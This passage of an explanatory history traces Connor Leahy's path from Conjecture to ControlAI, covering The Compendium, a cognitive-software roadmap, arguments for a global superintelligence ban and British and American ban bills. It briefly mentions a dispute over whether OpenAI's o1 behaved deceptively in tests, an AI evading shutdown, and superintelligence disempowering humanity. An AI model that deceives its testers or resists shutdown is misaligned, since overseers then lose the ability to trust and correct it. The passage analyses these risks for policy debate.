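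The chapter is awkward for Conjecture, which was itself a technical safety effort. Its roughly $10 million in funding was at most a hundredth of the sum that Leahy and his co-authors thought necessary. The problem of checking also applies to cognitive emulation, because Conjecture wanted to use emulation for alignment research. The readable record should make checking faster than with an ordinary model, but someone would still have to read it. That would further slow a method that already depended on someone slowing the AI race.

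### Who is racing, and why

Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that economics alone could not explain the race, and described five overlapping groups taking part in it. "Utopists", including Anthropic and many people at OpenAI in his view, believe they must build AGI because they are the good guys. Big technology companies want power and now provide most of the resources. Accelerationists think new technology is always good. A small group of "zealots" would welcome the replacement of humanity, and opportunists follow the money. He considered the utopists the biggest problem because a perfect future can justify almost any risk. Sorting people by their real motives is mostly a matter of judgement, although companies do make grand public statements about their aims.

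He wanted to "drive a wedge" between people in the AI safety movement who want to stop AGI and those who would accept it from the right company. Policymakers in Washington, he said, hear from the movement that AI may kill everyone, ask whether they should ban it, and are baffled when told no. He likened AI companies to tobacco firms that kept calling for more studies. By his account, a senator once quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the threat to humanity's survival and assumed Altman meant jobs, and Altman did not correct him.

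Readers thought "The Compendium" was unfair to the companies in places. "The Compendium" calls present AI governance "reactive" because it acts after harm occurs. One reader correctly objected that responsible scaling policies, as written, define dangerous levels of ability and the safeguards for them before any model reaches those levels. Leahy and his co-authors had a stronger case when they complained that companies can rewrite the policies and that no government enforces them. The reader agreed about enforcement but thought it sensible to revise the rules while people were still learning what works.

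The same reader caught a misleading quotation. The Compendium accused Anthropic of breaking its word by releasing Claude, because the company had written that it did not generally publish "this kind of work" for fear of speeding up AI. The charge is much weaker when the rest of Anthropic's paragraph is included, which explains that the company held Claude back in 2022 and began to release it once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. The reader took "publish" to mean research methods, not products.

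Leahy most harshly criticized the "entente" strategy, under which democracies would develop powerful AI before China. *The Hopium Wars*, an essay that also attacks the strategy, quotes Amodei's version, in which a coalition of democracies seeks "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". Leahy said that whoever builds AGI in a race will lose control of it. In his view, everyone dies if China races, and they die slightly sooner if America races too. He therefore denied that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does.

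An example with invented numbers illustrates how much depends on the chance of keeping control. Suppose a country values its own controlled AGI at 1, a rival's controlled AGI at 0.2, a world without AGI at 0.6, and extinction at 0. Suppose also that any AGI has a 10% chance of staying under control, and that two racing countries are equally likely to win.

| | Rival holds off | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
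| Country holds off | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Country races | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The country should hold off if its rival does, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty that both sides trusted could end the race. This supports Leahy's politics. But if the rival will race anyway, racing is still slightly better. That advantage disappears only when the chance of control falls to zero, and Leahy argued only that the chance was low.

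### Corrections and the tone of the prologue

Several readers checked the figures. "The Compendium" said that data centres training modern AIs use up to "the yearly consumption of 1000 average US households". One reader calculated that a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 150 megawatts, as much as 121,000 households. Even if the comparison meant the energy for a single training run, the figure was too low, because training Meta's largest Llama 3 model had used about as much as 3,800 households do in a year. The same reader noted that "The Compendium" said the first cluster of 100,000 chips would arrive later that year, but one had been running since September.

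Another mistake exaggerated the fall in training costs. A footnote compared the $43,000 it took to train GPT-2 in 2019 with $20 in 2024, but the $20 model was less than a tenth of the size. Training the full-sized model in 2024 cost about $250, so the cost had fallen about 170-fold, not 2,150-fold. The only comment on the EA Forum copy of the post by Leahy and colleagues was also about a footnote, which gave training costs per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The commenter pointed out that this cost depends on the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips.

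The five accepted the correction about GPT-2 and promised to make it in the next minor version, though they said the point still stood. They agreed to check the household figure. A reader also objected to their account of the dispute over whether OpenAI's o1 model had been deceptive, because critics thought the testers had induced the behaviour. The five agreed to reread the evidence and said they would probably rephrase the passage. None of these errors affects the main argument, and the household figure understated the scale of AI computing.

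Another complaint was about the prologue, which included the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing and the phrase "machines of hateful competition". A reader warned that this made AI developers sound as if they meant to do harm, and suggested that "indifferent" would be more accurate than "hateful", since the argument does not depend on hatred. The reply was that the adversarial tone was "an explicit choice", limited to the prologue, and that they would wait to see whether it put people off. Leahy's wish to drive a wedge makes the choice easier to understand, but the reader had a point, because "The Compendium" argues elsewhere that AI would be dangerous even without malice.

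Some readers also debated whether an opening about human evolution would put off religious Americans. A former creationist thought the opening was not worth changing, because most religious conservatives reject the possibility of human extinction anyway and would need quite different arguments.

### How the actions add up

"The Compendium" ends by asking ordinary people to act. A forum user named Akash liked the list of concrete steps but found it odd to tell people this is the most important issue in the world and then advise them "to post on Twitter and talk to your friends". He thought people willing to devote their careers to the problem needed something more ambitious. In his view, well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had achieved more in recent years through public and policy work than through research. He also knew roughly ten less famous people who had left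 technical research over the previous year to inform policymakers, and thought their work was probably far more useful than if they had stayed.

One of the five replied that they had written a section on how the recommended actions add up to preventing extinction, but cut it at the last minute because they had not managed to make the point clearly enough before their deadline. The respondent conceded that communication and civic action do not add up to the policies of "A Narrow Path", but called them bottlenecks that any good plan must address, because no government will stop superintelligence while few people know or care about it. The respondent also encouraged people to take government jobs if they were willing to press for rules that seemed politically impossible and to help officials understand the subject.

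That answer explains why public awareness is necessary but not how it would lead to legislation. One hostile commenter doubted that it could, saying that fewer than a dozen people attend protests by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, and that the public ignores alignment because it finds the arguments unconvincing, not because it hasn't heard them. Leahy told the Future of Life Institute that in Amodei's place he would go to the president, found a political party, and bring in trade unions and other countries. He did not want to forbid AGI forever, but thought that humanity should decide democratically, rather than leave the choice to a company.

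Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, later reached a similar political conclusion. Their 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use current, safe AI. The proposal describes the goal in more detail, but Akash had asked how to achieve it.

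## The end of Conjecture and the move to ControlAI, December 2024 to 2026

"The Compendium" argued that technical research would not solve the control problem in time, but Conjecture continued its own. In early December 2024, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) set out five phases of work on "cognitive software", meaning programs for tasks that a manager can write on a sheet of paper for an intern but that nobody can yet write in ordinary code.

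### The roadmap

Leahy and Alfour wanted developers to treat AI as software that someone has to test and maintain. Programmers can test one part of an ordinary program on its own, but they can't do this with a neural network, and a change that improves one evaluation often makes another worse without warning. Leahy and Alfour also thought the complexity of neural networks let companies escape blame. If a Facebook engineer wrote a line of code that cut the popularity of users from an ethnic minority by 10%, a court could find the line and the person who wrote it, but if a neural network learned to do the same, the company could blame the algorithm.

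The first two phases were developer tools. Tactics, an online platform, turned a one-line request to a language model, such as one for "a random fluffy mammal", into a service that other programs could call. CTAC was Conjecture's own programming language, partly modelled on the command language of Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Coq's users can try a step, and the proof returns to its earlier state if the step fails. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI, such as "reflect", which would make a system review the record of what it had just done. They called CTAC "an early proof of concept".

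These tools sent their requests to existing language models, and users could switch between providers. In Conjecture's 2023 terms, every such request was Magic. The surrounding code could limit what the model received and what happened to its answer, which was useful but far from enough to make the system bounded.

Phase 3 was about combining many simple programs. The example was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs called skills, and later skills reuse earlier ones. Leahy and Alfour imagined a similar system that could use a computer's keyboard and mouse. People could read each program before it ran, pause it while it ran, or study the record afterwards. However, Leahy and Alfour noticed that Voyager's collection got worse as it grew, going from sensible skills such as "mineCoalOre" to "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would write one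 coal-mining skill and let the user choose the number. With thousands of near-duplicates, someone could still read any single file but could hardly say what the whole collection could do. Commenters had raised the same difficulty about cognitive emulation in 2023, and the roadmap names it as the problem Phase 3 has to solve.

In Phase 4, Leahy and Alfour proposed "deliberate teaching" for tasks that need a change in the model itself. The developer would add one piece of knowledge, check whether the model had learned it and what else it had inferred from it, and undo the change if the result was bad. For instance, a model that learns to program should not pick up human psychology from the comments that programmers leave in their code. In the extreme version, an "Empty Language Model" would first learn patterns without facts, and its builders would then add facts one by one. Leahy and Alfour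 said they could not afford to build one and were working on the later training of existing models instead. They called this research "highly speculative", but wrote that they thought they knew "how to get all the way". They published no results with the roadmap that would let a reader check this claim.

Cognitive emulation, which had been a stopgap in 2023, became Phase 5, the end of a long software programme, and its emphasis moved towards teaching. Mathematicians pass on many of their proof techniques by word of mouth, and Leahy and Alfour wanted to capture such intuitions well enough for software to reuse them. This partly answers the chess player's objection that skill rests on opaque intuition, although they did not yet explain how to do it.

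They also wrote that the whole roadmap assumed a decision not to go straight for superintelligence, and referred readers to "A Narrow Path" for how countries might make that decision. Conjecture had started out looking for a technical way to avert disaster, but by the end of 2024 its technical plan assumed that laws had already averted it.

### The end of the company

In 2025 Conjecture shifted towards a commercial product. In March 2026, according to Wikipedia's article on him, Leahy announced in a retrospective that the company was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised.

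*Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a third party's digest of his interviews and writings, links the 2025 change to a shortage of funding and to commercial competition. It does not name the product or the competitors, or give the size of the shortfall. Leahy and Alfour's admission that they could not afford an Empty Language Model is better evidence that money was short, since it comes from the founders and predates the change.

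According to the digest, the retrospective also gave a broader reason. Leahy thought that technology had advanced faster than society's ability to build institutions that could govern it, and that technical progress would not be enough without trustworthy institutions and statecraft. He still wanted technology to serve human flourishing, and chose policy work as his next step. He looked back fondly on Conjecture's London base, which had kept the company at some distance from San Francisco's enthusiasm for faster AI. The digest includes no verdict from him on whether cognitive emulation had worked and no admission of a particular mistake, so it provides little basis for judging how much each reason counted.

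Leahy was joining people he knew well. Miotti, who leads ControlAI, had written "The Compendium" with him. Alfour, his co-founder at Conjecture, had designed ControlAI's main strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan. Alfour (2026) explained this in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* a month before the announcement.

### Why he wants the ban first

As ControlAI's US director, Leahy argues for an international ban on superintelligence, with monitoring, because he does not trust voluntary promises from companies. *Lessons from Connor Leahy* summarises his argument that governments have to act before superintelligence exists, because they could not reliably regain control afterwards. Like Miotti, he expects data centres and the chip supply to make monitoring feasible. In parliamentary testimony in 2025, he had urged governments to prevent superintelligence at home and internationally,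 and then to regulate related technologies that have both harmless and dangerous uses. He was one of several witnesses Canadian parliamentarians heard on the subject.

By mid-April 2026 Leahy had published a LessWrong post, *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned*, answering the many people in AI safety who would rather build a safe superintelligence than forbid one. He thinks nearly all their proposals are unworkable, but for the sake of argument he grants that someone has a research plan that would produce a superintelligence its makers can control. He argues that carrying out the plan would require learning a great deal about how to build intelligence, and that the researchers would learn how to build an uncontrolled system first, because it is "vastly easier to build" and lies on the same technical path. The project could then build it by accident, someone could leave and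 build it elsewhere, or an outsider could work out how to build it from the published papers.

One commenter restated Leahy's three ways to avoid this outcome. The project could maintain absolute secrecy and control, take a technical route that gives no help to anyone building an unsafe system, or work under a global ban. Leahy concluded that a powerfully enforced ban must be in place before anyone considers starting. He described an attempt to build superintelligence without such a ban as an open threat of violent conquest.

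The argument is stronger than a claim that safe superintelligence is impossible, because it still holds if somebody finds a way to build one. It depends on the premise that the unsafe version comes first, which one commenter rejected. He argued that GPT-3.5 was far more useful than GPT-3 because OpenAI had used human feedback to aim it at goals, so anyone who wants a superintelligence for a purpose has to solve safety in the process of building it. Commercial pressure gives companies a reason to make models obey in ordinary use. But a model that behaves well in conversation may not behave well when it has tools, and a company could sell such a model for a long time before that difference caused a disaster.

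Another commenter, who had written *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, believed the world could survive an unsafe superintelligence if safe ones had the vast majority of the computing power. Several people replied that the unsafe system might first appear inside a leading laboratory, running on its machines. Others pointed out that attack can take far fewer resources than defence, since a system might need little computing power to help someone release smallpox. He answered that defenders would use some of their resources to close such gaps and that the attacker's advantage is finite. He may be right about a world in which safe systems already dominate, but Leahy was asking how anyone could get there without building an unsafe one along the way.

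A reader more sympathetic to a ban said it was meant to delay superintelligence until the safe kind is about as easy to build as the unsafe kind. Someone objected that nobody can know how much harder the safe kind still is to build, so any project with rivals will deploy too early. If so, governments would not know when to lift the ban either, and Leahy's post includes no test for deciding this.

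### What ControlAI has achieved

The organisation Leahy joined had grown quickly. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026), fewer than 15 people briefed more than 200 parliamentarians between December 2024 and January 2026, and over 110 British lawmakers backed the campaign. By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 offices in the US Congress. By August, its campaign website, *Superintelligent AI*, listed more than 400 lawmakers briefed in four countries, with over 125 supporters in Britain and over 30 in Canada. Most of this happened before Leahy became US director, so it is weak evidence of his own effect.

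The most detailed analysis, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, is by two allies of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-writer. They disclosed that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group whose founders include ControlAI staff, and that they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They counted 125 British supporters on 5 May 2026, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had won their support, starting with no parliamentary contacts.

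lgonza and the co-writer also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The result depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were almost equally divided between the House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so it had about 47 MPs. The table uses the analysis's own figures to compare it, on MPs alone, with a campaign for a climate and nature bill (Zero Hour), one for a referendum on the European Union (the People's Pledge) and one for a climate law (Friends of the Earth's Big Ask).

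| Campaign | MPs who signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 47 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | 192 | 5.5 years | about 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | about 118 |

On this measure ControlAI is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. It had a harder start because few people in Parliament had heard of superintelligence, whereas the People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask had at least 120 staff and asked MPs only to sign a motion. ControlAI has done well for a very small team with an unfamiliar cause, but its progress has not been exceptionally fast.

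The text that the British lawmakers signed is also milder than ControlAI's goal. In it, they state that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but they do not ask for a ban. Someone who wants licensing and safety tests could sign it in good conscience, so the 125 signatures do not show how many lawmakers support a ban.

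Outside sources confirm parts of this account. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the campaign had passed 100 supporters, though the number came from ControlAI's own blog. Miotti credits ControlAI's work with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. These took place, but the claim that ControlAI caused them comes from the group and its allies.

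### Bills in London and Washington

ControlAI's influence on legislation is clearest in Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's input and proposed it in March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

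Sobel later introduced a separate bill to ban superintelligence. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report from the law firm Pinsent Masons, ControlAI drew up the text. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, restrict work that leads towards superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Private members' bills like this one very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

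In the United States, ControlAI backed a bipartisan bill for an AI "kill switch" (Rep. Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Miotti welcomed the bill in a post titled "The First American Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI Is Here". ControlAI had said it was working with legislators outside Britain on similar bans, but Out-Law credits it with drafting only the British bill.

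The American bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules. MeriTalk reported that the regulator would be a cabinet-level agency. Sen. Bernie Sanders said in a statement from his office that he wanted the ban to apply "at home and around the world".

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that could plan and carry out a way to disempower humanity. The second covers any system that can "match or exceed" human mental performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition also covers AGI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman,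 said the model might qualify as AGI. If it does, the bill could ban a product that was already on the market.

The pause is also in tension with ControlAI's own policy. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposed a domestic ban on new data centres as "unilateral disarmament" and favoured conditional agreements, under which no country gives something up while its rivals carry on. A pause on American developers alone is open to the same objection, at least until other countries join.

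### Objections to the bill and the strategy

In a LessWrong discussion, *Sen. Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Greg Casar (D-TX) introduce*, supporters of a ban gave the most detailed criticism of the bill. Many were delighted, but several feared that a bill from the left would make AI safety a partisan issue. One argued that a 10% chance of a Republican and a Democrat sponsoring a bill together might be worth more than a 50% chance of two left-wing Democrats doing so. Another replied that senators from both parties had been speaking out about AGI at roughly similar rates, and someone else noted that data centres were unpopular with conservative voters too. These replies give reasons to hope that Republicans might support some kind of limit, but none had sponsored this bill.

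The definitions also worried readers. A regulator cannot wait for a system to overthrow a government before deciding that it is illegal, and one commenter doubted that anyone can yet measure the warning signs, such as an ability to evade shutdown. Another asked how the pause would affect advanced but specialised systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. One reader thought it absurd to expect safety from giving the executive branch more power. Another wanted the ban to end once a working alignment method existed, because aligned superintelligence could bring enormous benefits. Leahy's argument is closer to this than to a permanent ban, since he thinks prohibition must come before work on a safe version can start.

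Few commenters expected the bill to pass. Out-Law had reached the same view before it was introduced, because the bill conflicted with the Trump administration's support for AI development and Republicans held the majority in Congress. Several readers still thought the bill would make later, weaker proposals seem moderate.

ControlAI's wider strategy had drawn criticism too. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimated that about $50 million a year would give ControlAI a "concrete chance" of securing an international ban on ASI within a few years. The LessWrong version was originally titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*. A reader voted against it because, according to a footnote, the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling", and asked whether ControlAI had any record of accurate forecasts. The reader changed the vote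 after the writers changed the title. They were right to change it, because a donor could easily have thought the 10% was calculated.

Another critic objected on the grounds of "mistake versus conflict theory", a distinction between disagreements that come from ignorance and those that come from opposed interests. ControlAI's approach suits the first kind better. Alfour argues that most policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that other organisations worry too much about persuasion and respectability. About half the British politicians ControlAI briefs go on to back its campaign, which offers some support for his approach. But backbenchers risk little by signing a statement, while a ban would cost AI companies a great deal. lgonza and the co-writer counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, against about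 one for ControlAI. Ministers who have heard the industry's case so often will not change course merely because someone tells them about the risk. Earlier in the same discussion, ControlAI had agreed that only a strong public movement could solve the problem, and said it planned to inform the public as well as lawmakers. Such a movement would address opposed interests better than briefings do.

A harsher critic accused ControlAI's leaders of being "consistently deceptive" and of blurring what they meant by existential risk. Miotti answered that they had talked about extinction in the mainstream press for years, and cited his 2023 article in TIME. ControlAI's public materials support him on that point, since extinction appears at the top of its website and in the statement it asks lawmakers to sign.

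Hardly any of these critics discuss Leahy's change of work. One commenter on his April post wished him luck in the new job, wrongly guessed that it was with PauseAI, and doubted he had enough time left to restrain Anthropic and OpenAI.
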